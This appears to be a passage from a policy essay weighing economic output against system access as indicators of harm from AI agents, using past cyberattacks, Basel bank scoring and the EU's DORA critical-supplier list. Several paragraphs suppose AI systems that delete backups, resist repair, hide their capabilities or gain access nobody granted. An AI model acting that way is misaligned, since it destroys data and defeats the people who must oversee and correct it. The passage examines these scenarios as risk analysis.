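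The selection also works in the other direction, because a backdoor like the one in XZ Utils, which nearly escaped notice, will never enter a table of incidents if nobody finds it. Henderson and colleagues found 150 or more smaller events, each hitting at least two organisations, which shows that catastrophes are not isolated flukes. Using the number of victims as a stand-in for cost, they found that an event ten times as large was about 5.5 times as rare. Each tenfold step up in size therefore adds about 1.8 times as much total loss as the step below, so the rare large events account for most of the cost.

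A harder objection to the authority view is that even the large events have barely affected the economy. The CrowdStrike outage cost at most what the United States produces in about an hour and a half. Johansmeyer's 24 catastrophes, over 27 years, cost only slightly more in total than the roughly $320 billion that natural disasters cost in 2024 alone. In his data, 82% of the losses came between 1998 and 2004, and no event since 2009 has reached the average loss. Suppliers' access to other firms' systems grew enormously over the same period, with cloud computing and automatic updates, so losses should have risen if access alone drove them.

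The evidence for the decline is shaky. For eight of the events, Johansmeyer's only source was Mi2g, a consultancy that critics accused of exaggerating the danger from hackers. If Mi2g's estimates were too high, the fall since 2004 was less steep than it looks, but the total would also be even smaller, which would strengthen the point about scale. Better security and faster recovery could also have offset the growth in access, which would be reassuring about the risk from AI agents.

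The size of the damage as a share of GDP also depends on which economy it is measured against. NotPetya cost about 0.012% of world output. Johansmeyer, in *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks*, puts its worst-case cost to Ukraine at 0.5% of GDP and argues that even this damage was temporary. In 2022 attackers shut down Costa Rica's tax and customs systems for weeks, and the losses may have reached about 2.3% of GDP. A small country that relies on one system can lose a far larger share of its GDP than the world average suggests.

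Past widespread disruptions show that access of this kind can stop airlines and hospitals for days and cause billions of dollars in losses, but people have so far repaired nearly all the damage. An AI agent with the same access would do more lasting damage only if something made repair harder. For example, the agent could delete the backups, as at PocketOS, or the same model could fail at many organisations that all need help on the same day.

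These cases support almost no conclusion about loss of control. In each one, people still controlled the machines, could unplug them and reinstall the software, and met no continued resistance once they had found the problem. The cases therefore cannot show whether people could repair the failure of a system that resisted them. SolarWinds and XZ Utils are the closest precedents because the intruders relied on patience and on looking harmless. They also have the smallest known damage in the table, so ranking the cases by known damage would put them last.

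### How financial regulators rank potential harm

Bank regulators face a similar problem. They rank banks by the harm their collapse could cause others, because they cannot wait for a collapse to find out and there have been too few past failures to estimate the harm from.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets standards for bank regulators around the world, scores large banks in five equally weighted categories: size, interconnectedness, substitutability, cross-border activity, and complexity. For each measure within a category, a bank's score is its share of the total for a sample of large banks, in hundredths of a percentage point. A bank whose average score reaches 130 must hold extra capital, which is owners' money that can absorb losses.

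Interconnectedness is how much a bank and other financial firms owe each other, and so how far its failure could spread to them. Aldasoro and colleagues cite a study of US banks, which estimated that an attack stopping any one of the five most active would affect 38% of the network on average. Substitutability is how easily customers could get the same service elsewhere. The committee estimates it from a bank's payments, its trading and the securities it holds for others.

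A hypothetical bank that mainly keeps securities safe for investment funds scores 50 for size, 100 for interconnectedness, 60 for cross-border activity, 60 for complexity and 500 for substitutability. Its average is 154, so it has to hold extra capital. If size were the only category, it would not have to. The committee capped the substitutability score at 500 because a few banks that dominated these services were getting higher totals than it had intended.

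Even the size category in the Basel score measures a bank's total exposures, roughly everything on which it could lose money, rather than its output. Exposures are a stock, like the $3 million in the furniture maker's account, and a bank can have huge exposures while adding little to GDP.

The European Union takes a similar approach to technology. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act lets regulators designate certain suppliers to banks and insurers as critical and supervise them directly. Regulators consider how a large-scale failure of the supplier would affect financial services, how important the financial firms that depend on it are, whether those firms rely on it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace. The supplier's own revenue is not a criterion. In November 2025 regulators published the first list of critical suppliers, which had 19 companies, including the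 cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but none that mainly develops AI models.

A model developer could reach that list with modest sales if enough large banks used its model to approve payments and could not easily switch. The Pentagon had no quick replacement for Claude for months, which suggests that this could happen before AI makes up much of anyone's output. But the EU criteria mostly measure dependence, so they fit harm caused by a service stopping. Two of the four catastrophes in the insurance claims were of that type. Attacks stopped Change Healthcare, which handles payments for American doctors and pharmacies, and CDK, whose software runs car dealerships, leaving their customers without an alternative.

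Substitutability does not measure the harm that misuse could cause. The payroll agent would be easy to replace, yet it could still empty the furniture maker's account. XZ Utils would also have been easy to replace, since other compression programs do the same job. A regulator who applied the EU criteria to AI agents without adding a question about access would miss both risks.

### Which indicator fits which harm

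Access is the better guide to how severe an organisation's losses from an incident could be. The breach studies support this, as do the AI accidents, in which the damage depended on whether the agent could reach live data and its backups. The victim's revenue still helps predict how often it will have incidents and what an ordinary one will cost. The value added by the tool itself has not proved useful at the organisational level.

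Widespread disruption depends on access at many organisations at once, so an official needs to know how many a product reaches, what it can change there, how long repairs would take and whether customers could use something else. GDP helps somewhat if a product is already large, because large products tend to have many users. It failed as an indicator for M.E.Doc and XZ Utils, and it would fail for a cheap AI model that thousands of firms had connected to their payment systems. A list of permissions would also fail unless it showed which products share a supplier. TechTarget reported that Microsoft made a similar point about the CrowdStrike outage, citing how closely suppliers and customers are connected.

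Neither indicator has a record of predicting loss of control, because it has never happened. Both could miss a system that hid its capabilities and gained access nobody had granted, as Jia Tan did with the XZ backdoor. An engineer found that backdoor because he was curious about a half-second delay, not because of a permission list or sales figure.
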